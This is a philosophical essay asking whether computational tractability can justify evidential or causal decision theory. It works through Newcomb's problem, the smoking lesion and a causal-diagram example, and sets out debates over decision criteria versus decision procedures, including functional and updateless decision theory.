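# Whether computational convenience can justify a decision theory

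## Two decision theories and two ways to defend them

Decision theory is the study of what an agent ought rationally to do, given what it believes and wants. Most of the field builds on the rule that a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, but philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about how to calculate expected utility. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on one's performing it. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose expected causal effects are best. The two often recommend the same act. Among people who distinguish them, CDT is the prevailing view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

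People defend each theory in two ways. They argue that it picks out the right acts, or that it is easy to apply because it takes fewer steps or requires less information. Ease of use obviously matters to someone who has to decide quickly, but it is much less clear that it has any bearing on which theory is right.

A decision problem has three ingredients. There are acts the agent can perform, states of the world the agent is unsure about, and utilities, which are numbers for how much the agent wants each outcome that an act and a state produce together. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the case of a student who wonders whether to study for an exam:

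| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

The bottom row beats the top row in both columns, but that doesn't make studying a waste of effort, because studying makes passing more likely. Suppose the student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. An act's expected utility is the average of its utilities, weighted by probability. Studying gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying gets 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

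The trouble is in the words "if she studies". They could mean "supposing she learns that she studies" or "supposing she makes it the case that she studies". EDT takes the first reading:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A & S)

Here P(S | A) is the ordinary conditional probability of the state given the act, P(S & A) divided by P(A). The sum runs over a partition, a set of mutually exclusive states, one of which must hold. Any partition works if each state, together with the act, determines everything the agent cares about.

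CDT has several formulas. The philosopher David Lewis proposed this one in 1981, and Brian Skyrms had a close relative of it:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A & K)

Each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does. The agent's act cannot affect which K is true, so every act gets the same weights. Our student might give 70% to "I pass only if I study", 20% to "I pass either way" and 10% to "I fail either way". Studying then scores 0.1 and not studying −0.6, exactly as before. The other common formula for CDT looks more like EDT's:

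EU(A) = Σ P(S | do(A)) × U(A & S)

The expression do(A) stands for an intervention, which sets the act from outside so that its usual causes no longer affect it.

### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

The physicist William Newcomb invented the case in which the two theories recommend different choices, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday a predictor forecast the choice. If it forecast that the agent would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 in that box. If it forecast that the agent would take both, it left the opaque box empty. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and the agent knows all this.

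Suppose the agent cares only about money, so that utility is just dollars. EDT's formula gives:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT favours taking one box by a large margin. On this formula, one box comes out ahead whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, which is barely better than chance.

For CDT, let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. The predictor has already filled it or left it empty, and nothing the agent does now can change that, so p is the same for both acts. Taking only the opaque box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. The predictor's accuracy therefore doesn't affect the comparison.

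The result of Lewis's formula depends on how the states are chosen. An equally accurate description of the problem uses the states "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", which have probabilities of 99% and 1%. Putting those into the formula in place of the Ks gives $990,000 and $11,000, the evidential figures. This happens because the agent's act affects whether the prediction is right. The prediction has already been made, so switching from one act to the other turns a right prediction into a wrong one. Lewis knew that the choice of states matters, and he allowed only hypotheses about causal dependence. A causal reasoner who uses his formula therefore has to know which states its act does not affect before it can calculate anything. EDT's formula can be used without this knowledge, which matters for any claim about which theory is easier to use.

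The smoking lesion is the standard attempt at a more realistic case than Newcomb's problem, whose predictor nobody has ever encountered. In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that a genetic disposition causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, which would explain why smokers get cancer more often. Suppose they had been right, so that smoking is harmless but a gene (a lesion, in the version that gave the case its name) inclines people to smoke and separately gives them cancer. An agent who would enjoy smoking, but cares far more about avoiding cancer, must decide whether to start. Stern calls this case Big Tobacco's Dream in *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*.

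A causal decision theorist smokes, because smoking is more pleasant whether or not the agent has the gene. An evidential decision theorist abstains, because taking up smoking would be evidence of the gene and so of future cancer. Many people find that absurd, since abstaining only hides the evidence and doesn't change whether the agent has the gene. Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence". If the gene works by producing a craving, an agent who notices the craving already has the evidence. Smoking adds nothing to it, so EDT permits smoking too. Stern therefore requires, in his version of the story, that the correlation between smoking and cancer persist given everything the agent knows.

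### Learning that something is so and making it so

Conditioning means revising one's probabilities on the supposition that one learns something is true, whereas intervention supposes that one makes it true. *Probabilistic Causal Models* gives the example of a garden sprinkler. Seeing it running is some evidence that it is the dry season, but turning it on oneself is not. The two theories' formulas differ only in which supposition they use.

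Causal diagrams make the contrast exact. A causal diagram is a graph with arrows from causes to effects and, for each variable, its probabilities given its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a worked example with three variables. Cheryl sometimes suffers from a potassium deficiency. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana and likely to get a migraine, but the banana has no effect on the migraine. The diagram has two arrows:

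banana ← deficiency → migraine

She has the deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days each probability is 0.1. A banana is worth 1 to her and a migraine is worth −20. She grabs whatever is at hand on her way to work, so she can't feel the deficiency or any craving, and the tickle defence doesn't apply.

EDT conditions on what Cheryl does. The probability that she has the deficiency and eats a banana is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability that she doesn't have it and eats one is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Learning that she eats a banana therefore raises her probability for the deficiency from 0.2 to 0.18/0.26, about 0.69, and her probability for a migraine is then about 0.65. If she learns that she doesn't eat one, the probability of a migraine is only about 0.12. The inference runs backwards along the arrow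 from deficiency to banana, then forwards along the arrow from deficiency to migraine. EDT's formula gives about −12 for eating the banana and −2.4 for going without, so according to EDT she should go without.

We represent an intervention by deleting the arrow that points into the banana variable. Something outside the diagram now decides whether she eats a banana, so her eating one is not evidence about her potassium. The probability of deficiency stays at 0.2, and the probability of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 whether she eats the banana or not. CDT's formula gives −4.2 for eating it and −5.2 for going without. The difference is the pleasure of eating the banana, just as the difference between taking two boxes and taking one is the visible $1,000. Medical researchers delete arrows in the same way when they toss a coin to decide who gets a drug and who gets a placebo, so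 that the patients' education and health insurance no longer influence who takes the drug.

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), thought much of the debate was misplaced. On their account, both sides can accept the same formula, conditional expected utility, and they differ over whether to condition on the act or on an intervention that brings it about. Stern, in *Decision and Intervention*, quotes them as locating the difference in "the causal processes at work in the context of decision making" and not in any norm of choice. Their view has some merit. If Cheryl is sure that she is intervening when she deliberates, then the diagram she believes in has no arrow into the banana variable. Conditioning and intervening then give her the same numbers, so she eats the banana even if she follows evidential decision theory.

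But it can't be a complete account, and *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* gives good reasons why. An intervention in the technical sense needs a cause of the act that is independent of the act's other causes, and there may not be one. Newcomb's predictor might err only because its evidence about the agent is imperfect, while the agent's dispositions fully determine the choice. Then there is no independent cause to break the arrow from dispositions to choice, yet the agent still has a decision to make.

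The essay also works through a numerical problem that it credits to Stern. An agent is evenly split between two causal hypotheses. An intervention and some outcome each have probability 0.9 on the first hypothesis and 0.1 on the second, and they are independent on both. Learning that the intervention occurred favours the first hypothesis, which raises the agent's probability for the outcome from 0.5 to 0.82, even though the agent is certain that the two are causally unrelated. An agent who conditions on interventions would therefore be acting on a spurious correlation. Lewis's formula already avoids this problem by weighting each causal hypothesis by the agent's credence in it before supposing any act. The essay concludes that CDT can do without interventions altogether.

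The formulas for CDT agree in Newcomb's problem and in Cheryl's case, so the choice between them doesn't affect the verdicts there. It might affect how much computation is needed. Deleting an arrow from a diagram one already has is quick, but listing every hypothesis about how the world depends on one's act may not be. Anyone who claims that CDT is easy or hard to compute therefore needs to say which version they mean.

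### What survives if computation is free

An agent that could finish any calculation instantly, never ran out of memory, and knew every probability its evidence supports would have no reason to save effort. It still wouldn't know what is in the opaque box, so Newcomb's problem would be as much a problem for this agent as for anyone.

A correctness argument for a theory is that its recommendations are the rational ones, however hard they are to work out. A tractability argument for a theory or method is that it needs little time, memory or information. Only correctness arguments keep their force for the imaginary agent.

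Most of the philosophical literature passes this test easily, because its arguments, if they work at all, work just as well for an agent with unlimited computing power. Some arguments appeal to verdicts about particular cases. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment takes Newcomb cases to support CDT and a set of examples from the philosopher Arif Ahmed to support EDT. Others appeal to general principles. Michael Nielsen, for example, argued in 2024 that only CDT respects the value of information.

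*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* offers a harder case for the test because it lists three advantages of EDT that differ in kind. One is that, under a standard theory of utility due to Richard Jeffrey, an act's evidential expected utility equals its utility, so a causal decision theorist must sometimes tell people to choose the less desirable of two acts. That is an argument for EDT's correctness, and a faster computer would not affect it.

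Another advantage of EDT is ease of calculation. One can skip the states, list the outcomes an act might have, and weight each by its probability given the act. This helps when an agent must choose between £10 for sure and a coin flip for £20 or nothing, and nobody flips the coin unless the agent picks the gamble. The states are awkward to specify, but the outcomes are easy to list, and both options have an expected value of £10. The shortcut is worthless to the agent with free computation. The textbook also gives a causal formula that skips the states in the same way, which reduces EDT's advantage. That formula uses the probability an outcome would have if the agent were to perform the act. The remaining difference is that conditional probabilities have a one-line definition and these "would" probabilities have no simple one.

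That leaves the third item on the list, which is that philosophers understand probabilistic independence far better than they understand causation. Bertrand Russell wanted to drop the word "cause" from philosophy entirely. Jeffrey kept causal relations out of his principles for the sake of parsimony, and Ellery Eells, who thought EDT could reach CDT's verdicts anyway, counted the economy in its favour. It is tempting to file this under convenience, but theoretical simplicity is not tractability. Simplicity is a matter of how few basic concepts a theory uses, and tractability of how much time, memory and information it takes to apply. A theory with few concepts has just as few when computation is free. (If "better understood" only means that people judge correlations faster than causes, that is a point about tractability after all.)

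Simplicity and tractability can conflict. The blog post *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist* describes an evidential reasoner whose full model of the world is far too large to reason about, because it must include everything that goes into the reasoner's own decision. The post proposes that, under certain conditions, this reasoner can borrow a causal diagram and delete everything upstream of the choice. This is clearly a tractability argument, because an agent with unlimited computation would lose nothing by keeping the whole model. Evidential decision theory has fewer concepts than causal decision theory, but here it needs causal tools to be tractable.

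Cheryl's case is a small example of the same thing. The evidential calculation requires the probabilities of her eating a banana, which the causal calculation never uses. However, if she had kept a diary of bananas and migraines, she could get the evidential figures by counting days, but she could not work out from the diary alone which causal arrows to draw. Which theory is easier to apply depends on what information the agent already has.

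The most modest claim is that convenience can justify using a method. An agent with one minute to decide has a good reason to prefer a calculation that takes one minute. That reason need not bear on whether the theory behind the method is correct, since maximising expected utility can be a procedure for making decisions or a standard for judging them. A bolder claim is that convenience can break a tie between theories. If the arguments for the correctness of EDT and CDT were equally strong, someone who had to adopt one might sensibly choose the one that takes less computation, though it is hard to see why that would be a reason to believe it. The boldest claim is that convenience can help make a theory correct. On that view, the arithmetic Cheryl saves by deleting an arrow would be part of the reason she ought to eat the banana, and buying a faster computer could change what she ought to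 do.

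## Standards of right choice and methods of choosing

Moral philosophers argued about convenience before decision theorists did. Act utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative would do more good. Its critics complained that nobody could live by it. Someone who stops to compare the results of saving a drowning man with those of leaving him is in effect leaving him while they calculate. Calculating is also an act, so a conscientious utilitarian seems to have to calculate whether to calculate, and so on without end.

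Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, thought these complaints showed at most that utilitarianism makes a poor decision procedure, meaning the steps an agent follows to reach a choice. In Bales's view, they did not refute it as a criterion of rightness, which is a standard for which acts are right, whether or not anyone can apply it.

Bales's paper, which also appeared in Polish as *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973), argues that the most beneficial act may be the only right one even if estimating consequences is a hopeless way to find it. A utilitarian may instead use rules of thumb, game theory, or whatever else has worked in similar situations. Bales compares this to physics. A person in a burning building who starts calculating from his own mass whether he would survive a jump will die in the fire, but nobody concludes from this that Newton's laws are useless. The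 utilitarian criterion of rightness can still be used to tell good rules of thumb from bad ones. A rule works well if people who accept it perform more of the acts that meet the criterion.

One of his examples, borrowed from the philosopher Richard Brandt, resembles Newcomb's problem. The British government has asked everyone in wartime to save gas and electricity by keeping their rooms no warmer than 50°F. A Frenchman staying in England would like 70°F. His extra gas won't affect the war effort if most people comply, and the war is lost anyway if most don't. He is more comfortable in a warmer room either way, so he turns up the heating, just as a causal decision theorist takes the second box whatever the predictor has done. If everyone in England reasons like this, they lose the war. Bales replied that act utilitarianism, as a criterion, can't imply that everyone may turn up the heating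 harmlessly, because everyone doing so would cause harm. The disaster comes from making decisions by estimating consequences.

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, distinguished the view that people should deliberate by asking which act does the most good from the view that the right act is the one that in fact does the most good. Someone can hold the second view and reject the first. For example, a timid employee who knows he will lose his nerve if he thinks about asking for a raise does better to ask without thinking about it first. Railton also imagined a demon who punishes humanity to the extent that people don't reason as Kantians. People who care about consequences would then have good reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory. Railton thought consequentialism could still be true in this case, because the conditions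 under which a theory is true differ from the conditions under which people should accept it.

Railton accepted the awkward result that the best disposition a person could have will sometimes lead to a wrong act. In his example, Juan spends money on an extra trip to see his wife Linda, who is feeling low, even though he knows the fare would do more good as a donation towards a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says that Juan acts wrongly but should keep the character that makes him do it, because a less devoted Juan might well do less good over his life.

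### Convenience as irrelevant to correctness

Bales and Railton provide the best case that convenience never bears on whether a theory is correct. Causal decision theory seems to be the kind of theory they had in mind, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as a criterion, an account of what makes a choice rational. On this view, the multiplications Cheryl saves by deleting an arrow from her diagram might be an excellent reason to delete it, but they have nothing to do with whether she ought to eat the banana.

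The position is harder to defend in decision theory than in ethics, though, because Bales defended it only for theories that judge acts by their actual consequences. CDT and EDT judge a choice in light of what the agent knew. Buying a lottery ticket at poor odds is a bad choice under both theories, even if the ticket wins. Since both theories already allow for missing information, someone might reasonably ask why they shouldn't also allow for people's limited ability to calculate.

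One answer is that an arithmetic error is a mistake in reasoning, whereas missing information is not. An agent who can't see into the opaque box may still reason perfectly, but one who multiplies 0.2 by 0.9 and gets 0.2 does not. This seems right for simple calculations but is less persuasive for one that would take a century, since failing to finish it isn't a mistake either. Someone who wants to keep convenience out of the criterion altogether has to say that an agent who can't finish such a calculation falls short of full rationality through no fault of her own. This position is coherent, and many philosophers treat rationality as an ideal that nobody reaches.

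### The demand that a theory be usable

The opposing view is that a theory nobody can apply is not correct. Its defenders often appeal to the principle that "ought" implies "can", but this principle supports their view less than it seems to. A person locked out of a safe can dial the six digits that open it, even though she can't tell which digits they are. Railton counted an act as available when the agent would succeed if she tried to perform it, and in that sense she can open the safe. Similarly, anyone facing Newcomb's problem can easily pick up one box or two. To reach a conclusion about computation, defenders of the view need the stronger principle that people ought to do only what they can work out that they ought to do.

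The philosopher Holly Smith's book *Making Morality Work* (2018) is about this stronger principle. Her Usability Demand requires that every agent be able to use an acceptable moral theory whenever she has a decision to make. According to Graham's (2019) review of the book, Smith defines use in terms of what the agent believes. Roughly, an agent can use a principle if she believes that some act open to her has the feature the principle prescribes, and if wanting to follow the principle would lead her from that belief to a prescription. The weaker form of the demand can be met even if her belief is false, but the stronger form also requires her beliefs to be true, so that anyone who uses the theory complies with it.

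Graham lists four reasons that Smith finds for demanding that a moral theory be usable. Some people think that being usable is part of the idea of morality. Others think it unfair if poorly informed people have no chance of living a successful moral life. The other two reasons concern results. A usable theory can improve social welfare, and it can get people to perform more of the acts it recommends. The argument from fairness doesn't carry over easily to decision theory, which doesn't claim that a rational life is open to everyone on equal terms. The argument from the idea of morality has a better chance of carrying over, because it is odd to call something a theory of rational choice if it could never help anyone choose.

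There are three ways to respond to the demand that a theory be usable. The austere response is to reject the demand and blame the agent's limits for any failure to apply the theory. The pragmatic response is to change the criterion until people can use it. The hybrid response is to keep the criterion and add a second tier of easier rules for people who can't apply it. Smith gives the austere response for people with false beliefs, because they can still use a theory in the weaker sense and, if ignorance excuses them, can also live blamelessly. She gives the hybrid response for people who are ignorant or uncertain, because on her definition they can't use the theory at all. For example, someone who merely thinks it likely that opening a safe would fulfil her duties can't use a principle that requires her to fulfil them.

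Smith's second tier is a ranked list of guides. The criterion is at the top, the rule of maximising expected value comes next, and the last guide permits every option. The agent follows the highest guide that she can use. If she doesn't know how to rank the guides, there are precepts for ranking them, and maxims for ranking the precepts. Graham doubts that people become less uncertain at each higher level. He also thinks the definition of use is too strict. In his example, pressing a button has a 50% chance of producing more utility than doing nothing and a 50% chance of having no effect. He thinks someone who believes only that she should maximise utility can obviously use that belief to decide to press it. The objection is fair, but the example is easy because pressing the button can't turn out worse than leaving it alone. If pressing it could also do harm, she would need a rule for handling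 risk as well as the belief that she should maximise utility.

Graham prefers the austere response throughout. Clarke-Doane (2021), in *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism*, goes further and argues that no moral theory is universally usable, even by agents who know every fact about what they ought to do.

In ethics, Smith treats expected value as a guide for people who can't apply the true standard, whereas defenders of CDT or EDT treat expected utility as the standard itself and any guides as secondary to it. An agent who is uncertain about the world can still apply either theory, since both take her probabilities as inputs. But until Cheryl does her arithmetic, she has no belief about which act has the higher expected utility, so by Smith's definition she can't use either theory.

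Requiring a correct theory to be usable by everyone counts equally against EDT and CDT, because each faces some problem too large for some agent. If the theory only has to be usable by the agent who is choosing, then which theory is correct depends on the information that agent happens to have. With only a diary of bananas and migraines, Cheryl could apply EDT but not CDT. Giving her a causal diagram would make CDT eligible, but it is hard to believe that this would change which theory is true. The hybrid response avoids both results because it uses convenience to select the method Cheryl follows, but not the standard by which her choice counts as rational.

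### Are the usual verdicts only rules of thumb?

In the blog post *Decision theories as heuristics*, Owen Cotton-Barratt claims that a lot of discussion of decision theories is about rough methods for agents with limited powers of reasoning, even when the people discussing them think otherwise. If he is right, ease of use matters much more. His main evidence is Newcomb's problem. People say that CDT takes both boxes because the choice can't affect their contents, and that EDT takes one because past one-boxers got rich. Cotton-Barratt thinks each verdict comes from applying a theory crudely to the most obvious features of the story, so a fuller application might reverse it.

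CDT's recommendation depends on how sure the agent is that there is no causal link from her choice to the contents of the box. If she doesn't understand how the predictor works, she may assign some small probability q to such a link. If the link is real, taking one box raises the chance of the million from 1% to 99%, which is worth $980,000. Taking one box costs her the visible $1,000 whether or not the link is real. So CDT recommends one box whenever q × $980,000 is more than $1,000, which is when q is above about 0.1%. A person who has just met an uncannily good predictor could easily be that unsure about causation.

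Cotton-Barratt points out that, for EDT, the record of past predictions is only part of the evidence. An evidential reasoner should also consider all the evidence against backwards causation and all the evidence that the contents of the box are already settled. He thinks this could lead her to take both boxes. But EDT's verdict is harder to reverse than CDT's. Her choice can still be evidence of where the money is even though the money is already in place, since the predictor may have studied the traits that produce the choice. EDT recommends taking both boxes only if the predictor's accuracy, given all her evidence, is below 50.05%. Evidence about the direction of causation doesn't lower it that far, but evidence about her own inclinations might, as in the tickle defence of smoking, if her choice then gave her no further evidence about the prediction.

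Both reversals are also limited in what they show. If the story stipulates that the agent is certain there is no causal link, and that she knows the predictor is 99% accurate whatever she does, then the calculations for the two theories are exact. Cotton-Barratt says he is only pointing out that a more careful specification could matter, not asking for one, and that people who are happy to argue without one must therefore be discussing the theories as heuristics. That is plausible for loosely described everyday cases, but less so for philosophers who stipulate the details so that they don't matter.

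Tractability is relevant when people compare decision theories as heuristics. Cotton-Barratt says that it matters if one theory needs a more detailed description of a situation to give good answers, or takes more computation. As a sample hypothesis, he suggests that CDT might be the best procedure when there are no other agents or only agents simple enough to model well, and updateless decision theory (UDT) might be the best when the other agents are too complex to model well. UDT, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed, tells an agent to follow the plan that would have looked best before it observed anything.

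One commenter under the post was more interested in idealised theories than in heuristics. The commenter wrote that until people work out the ideal, they don't know what they are trying to approximate or how well they are doing it. The commenter added that UDT matters even when no other agents are involved, as with a lone driver who can't remember which motorway exit he has reached.

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the same reply and added an objection to the treatment of CDT. Suppose someone rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper, seals them in separate envelopes, and sends one to Alpha Centauri. If she opens the other envelope once the first has arrived, she immediately learns what is on the distant slip without affecting it. Soares thinks the agent's choice and the predictor's forecast also have a real but non-causal connection.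 A causal reasoner who gives 0.1% probability to backwards causation would reach the answer he favours by believing in something that isn't there. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, written to motivate research on decision theory for artificial systems, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) similarly argue that neither standard theory describes an ideal procedure suitable for such systems to approximate.

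Cotton-Barratt conceded that the ideal might be more worth studying, but he didn't agree that one has to find it first. He answered that one can rank heuristics by how well they perform when somebody implements them, which requires only a model of the world and of what is valuable.

He is right about most problems. A doctor can find out which of two rules for diagnosing appendicitis saves more patients without a theory of ideal choice. In Newcomb's problem, however, people disagree about what it means to perform well. On average, people who follow the rule "take one box" win $979,000 more than people who follow "take both". But if the contents of the box are held fixed, taking both yields $1,000 more. An evidential decision theorist would choose the first measure and a causal decision theorist the second. So a ranking by performance is informative where CDT and EDT agree, but where they disagree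 it tends to assume an answer to the dispute. Bales had made the related point about ethics that one needs a standard a procedure fails to meet before calling it a failure.

### Theories that advise against their own use

Sometimes CDT recommends that an agent stop following CDT. Suppose an agent learns on Monday that a predictor will examine her on Tuesday and that she will face the boxes on Wednesday. Someone offers her a contract that will force her to take only the opaque box. If she signs, her signature causes the predictor to expect one box, with 99% reliability, so signing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she doesn't sign, she knows that on Wednesday she will take both boxes and that the predictor will probably foresee it, so she can expect $11,000. EDT's formula gives the same figures for the choice between the boxes, but here the difference is a causal effect of signing.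 CDT therefore recommends paying up to $979,000 for the contract.

On Wednesday the predictor has already finished, so signing the contract could only cost her $1,000, and CDT recommends refusing. It would also recommend refusing on Monday if the predictor had examined her the week before. CDT therefore recommends a mixed procedure rather than a wholesale conversion to EDT. The mixed procedure takes one box only when the agent adopts it early enough to influence the prediction.

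Nobody in this debate objects to signing. Schwarz, a philosopher who defends CDT, calls it uncontroversial that an agent who can commit beforehand to taking one box should do so. He adds that such a commitment turns the later self into an automaton that carries out a plan and no longer makes a decision. On that account, Monday's choice and Wednesday's choice are different problems, and CDT gives the right answer to each. This is also Railton's position about Juan, that the agent should acquire a disposition that will make her do something she would have no reason to do if she were still free to choose.

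EDT also recommends against its own use in some cases, so if this kind of self-defeat is a fault, both theories have it. In a version of Newcomb's problem that Schwarz discusses in *On Functional Decision Theory*, both boxes are transparent. An agent who can see the million gains no further evidence about the contents from her choice, so EDT values taking both boxes at $1,001,000 and taking one at $1,000,000, and she takes both. A good predictor expects this, so the box that could have held the million will usually be empty. If she had heard about the experiment the day before, EDT would have recommended that she bind herself to take one box.

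Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that decision theorists have been judging the wrong thing. They hold that an agent should treat her decision as the output of a fixed function and ask which output of that function would have the best results. This is a version of the view that we should judge procedures, and that an act is rational if it comes from a good one. Ethics has versions of this view too. In *Motive Utilitarianism*, Adams (1976) considered applying the test of utility to motives, and suggested that people might have a duty to do whatever the most useful kind of conscience would demand. Railton rejected the suggestion because the most useful conscience may sometimes demand an act with worse consequences than another act the person could perform.

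The best argument for judging decision procedures is that they let an agent do without contracts. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal decision theorist would gladly sign a contract to take one box before the prediction, but would refuse a contract not to smoke in the smoking lesion case, because not smoking has no effect on the lesion. If a causal decision theorist treats the two cases so differently before the choice, they argue, the difference should also matter at the time of the choice. Their own theory recommends taking one box and smoking.

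Schwarz objects that people can be better off being irrational. In his example, someone faces ruin unless she pays a blackmailer $1, just this once. People who never pay may attract fewer blackmailers, but she is already being blackmailed, and he thinks it would be insane not to pay. He grants that an engineer who wants to build a successful agent should consider how its dispositions will affect the situations it meets, but the best design depends on the environment. If someone were punishing agents who follow Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, the engineer would be wise to build an agent that follows a different one, and this would have no bearing on which theory is correct. Yudkowsky and Soares's partial reply is that punishing agents for following a particular theory is unfair in a way that Newcomb's predictor isn't, because the predictor responds only to what agents will choose, not to how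 they reason.

A criterion of right choice that judges procedures instead of acts can count computing time only if it evaluates the algorithm. If an algorithm takes all day to run, the lost day is one of its effects. Yudkowsky and Soares evaluate a function, which fixes an output for every input. Two algorithms that compute the same function give the same outputs, even if one takes a second and the other a year, so judging functions instead of acts does not make convenience part of the criterion.

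### Garfinkel's argument and the replies to it

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, drew the same distinction in November 2019 in *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, an internet forum thread where Shlegeris took questions. He used the label R_CDT for causal decision theory as a criterion of rightness and P_CDT for the procedure of deciding by causal calculation. He was willing to grant that agents who implement P_CDT earn less than agents who implement something else. It would follow that agents shouldn't implement P_CDT, but someone can believe that and still believe that R_CDT is true, just as a utilitarian can believe that people shouldn't go around making utilitarian calculations.

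The failure of P_CDT implies that R_CDT is false only with a further premise. Garfinkel thought this premise had to be that a true criterion wouldn't recommend against its own use. He called this an intuition and remarked that moral philosophers usually treat it as a fairly weak reason for rejecting a theory. He also thought that most academic decision theorists weren't asking which procedure to build into an agent.

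A commenter who defended MIRI's work objected that its researchers mainly cared about the criterion. He said this was one reason they called their theory "functional" rather than "algorithmic" decision theory, since it concerns the outcomes an agent produces and not the steps by which it gets there. He said that their standard was success, and that CDT and EDT had seemed equally respectable for so long because neither beats the other in every case. Another reply was that if R_CDT implies that everyone should follow something like UDT, keeping R_CDT only adds ugliness and a loss of utility to UDT, so one might as well adopt UDT as the criterion too. Garfinkel couldn't see the ugliness, and didn't think the elegance of a recommended procedure was relevant to whether the criterion was correct.

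He did mention that the dispute would end if there were no facts about what people ought to do, since neither R_CDT nor any rival would then be correct. The only remaining questions would be what resources various procedures require and what they achieve, and convenience would matter to those. But a tractability argument would still not support the truth of CDT or EDT, because neither would be true.

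### Convenience as a tie-breaker

A more cautious view is that convenience matters only when everything else is equal. This is easy to accept for methods. If two calculations always lead to the same choice, there is no reason to use the slower one. Similarly, someone who can't decide between CDT and EDT, but will only ever face problems on which they agree, can reasonably learn whichever is quicker for her without deciding which is true.

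Computational convenience is a much weaker tie-breaker when it is used as a reason for belief. Scientists often prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the data equally well, and they may have grounds to think that simple hypotheses are more often true. Nobody has offered comparable grounds for thinking that true theories of rationality are quick to compute. If the arguments for CDT and EDT really are balanced, the natural conclusion is to be unsure which is true.

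Even for practical purposes, the stakes can be unequal when the arguments for two theories are equally strong. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes loses $979,000 according to EDT, whereas taking one box loses only $1,000 according to CDT. Someone who gives each theory a 50% chance of being right, and who thinks these losses are comparable, has a strong reason to take one box. Philosophers dispute whether losses can be compared across theories. But if they can, the saving in arithmetic would have to be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to justify taking both boxes.

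## Arguments that a theory's recommendations are correct

The most familiar argument for CDT starts from medical cases such as the smoking lesion. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) uses a version from the philosopher Andy Egan, in which an agent called Susan is deciding whether to smoke. The argument's two premises are that Susan ought to smoke and that EDT tells her not to.

Defenders of EDT usually deny the second premise by appealing to the tickle defence. Eells's version, in *Rational Decision and Causality*, requires Susan to know her own beliefs and desires, but not every agent knows theirs.

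The first premise usually rests on intuition, but Greene gives a reason for it. In a large population where some process unrelated to anyone's choices gives a certain share of people the lesion, there would be just as many cancers if everyone smoked as if no one did. Only the amount of pleasure would differ. Converting everyone to a different decision theory wouldn't prevent any cancers either. The argument doesn't depend on how hard the calculations are for Susan, so it applies equally to an agent that can calculate without effort.

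### Dominance

The main argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem relies on a principle called dominance. As Eells states it, an agent who must perform either A or B should perform A if her choice doesn't causally affect which of two states holds and she is better off with A in either state. The student deciding whether to study can't use the principle, even though not studying looks better in both columns of her table, because studying affects whether she passes. The agent in Newcomb's problem can use it, because her choice doesn't affect what is in the opaque box and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever is there.

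Evidential decision theorists can also accept a dominance principle, but Greene notes that their second condition requires the states to be evidentially independent of the acts. Newcomb's problem fails that condition, since taking one box is excellent evidence that the million is there. The argument for taking two boxes therefore depends on requiring causal rather than evidential independence, which is what the two sides disagree about.

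Kment presents a related argument, based on one of Nozick's, that doesn't mention causation. If you knew what was in the opaque box, you would take both boxes, whether it held a million dollars or nothing. You can work this out without looking, and it seems sensible to defer to a version of yourself who has more information.

This is harder for EDT to answer, because an evidential reasoner who saw the contents would take both boxes. She has to say that she shouldn't defer to her better-informed self, and she would even pay up to $979,000 not to look. If she doesn't look, she takes one box and expects $990,000. If she looks, she will take both, and a predictor equally good at foreseeing this will probably have left the opaque box empty, so she expects $11,000. Cases like this are behind Nielsen's claim that only CDT respects the value of information. The evidential reasoner's best reply is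 that people who look do end up poorer.

Neither argument has a premise about how much computation a theory requires. Dominance reasoning requires very little, since it settles Newcomb's problem without any probabilities, but nobody offers this as a reason to think the dominance principle is true.

### Why one-boxers end up richer

The best-known argument for EDT is called "why ain'cha rich?" Its first premise is that people who take one box predictably leave with far more money than people who take both. Its second is that a rational agent who wants only money shouldn't predictably end up with less of it than an irrational one. It follows that taking both boxes isn't rational.

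Causal decision theorists reject the second premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they respond that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. Greene thinks this isn't quite accurate, because the predictor rewards anyone it predicts will take one box, whatever their reasons. He thinks causal decision theorists should instead accept that rational agents sometimes end up worse off.

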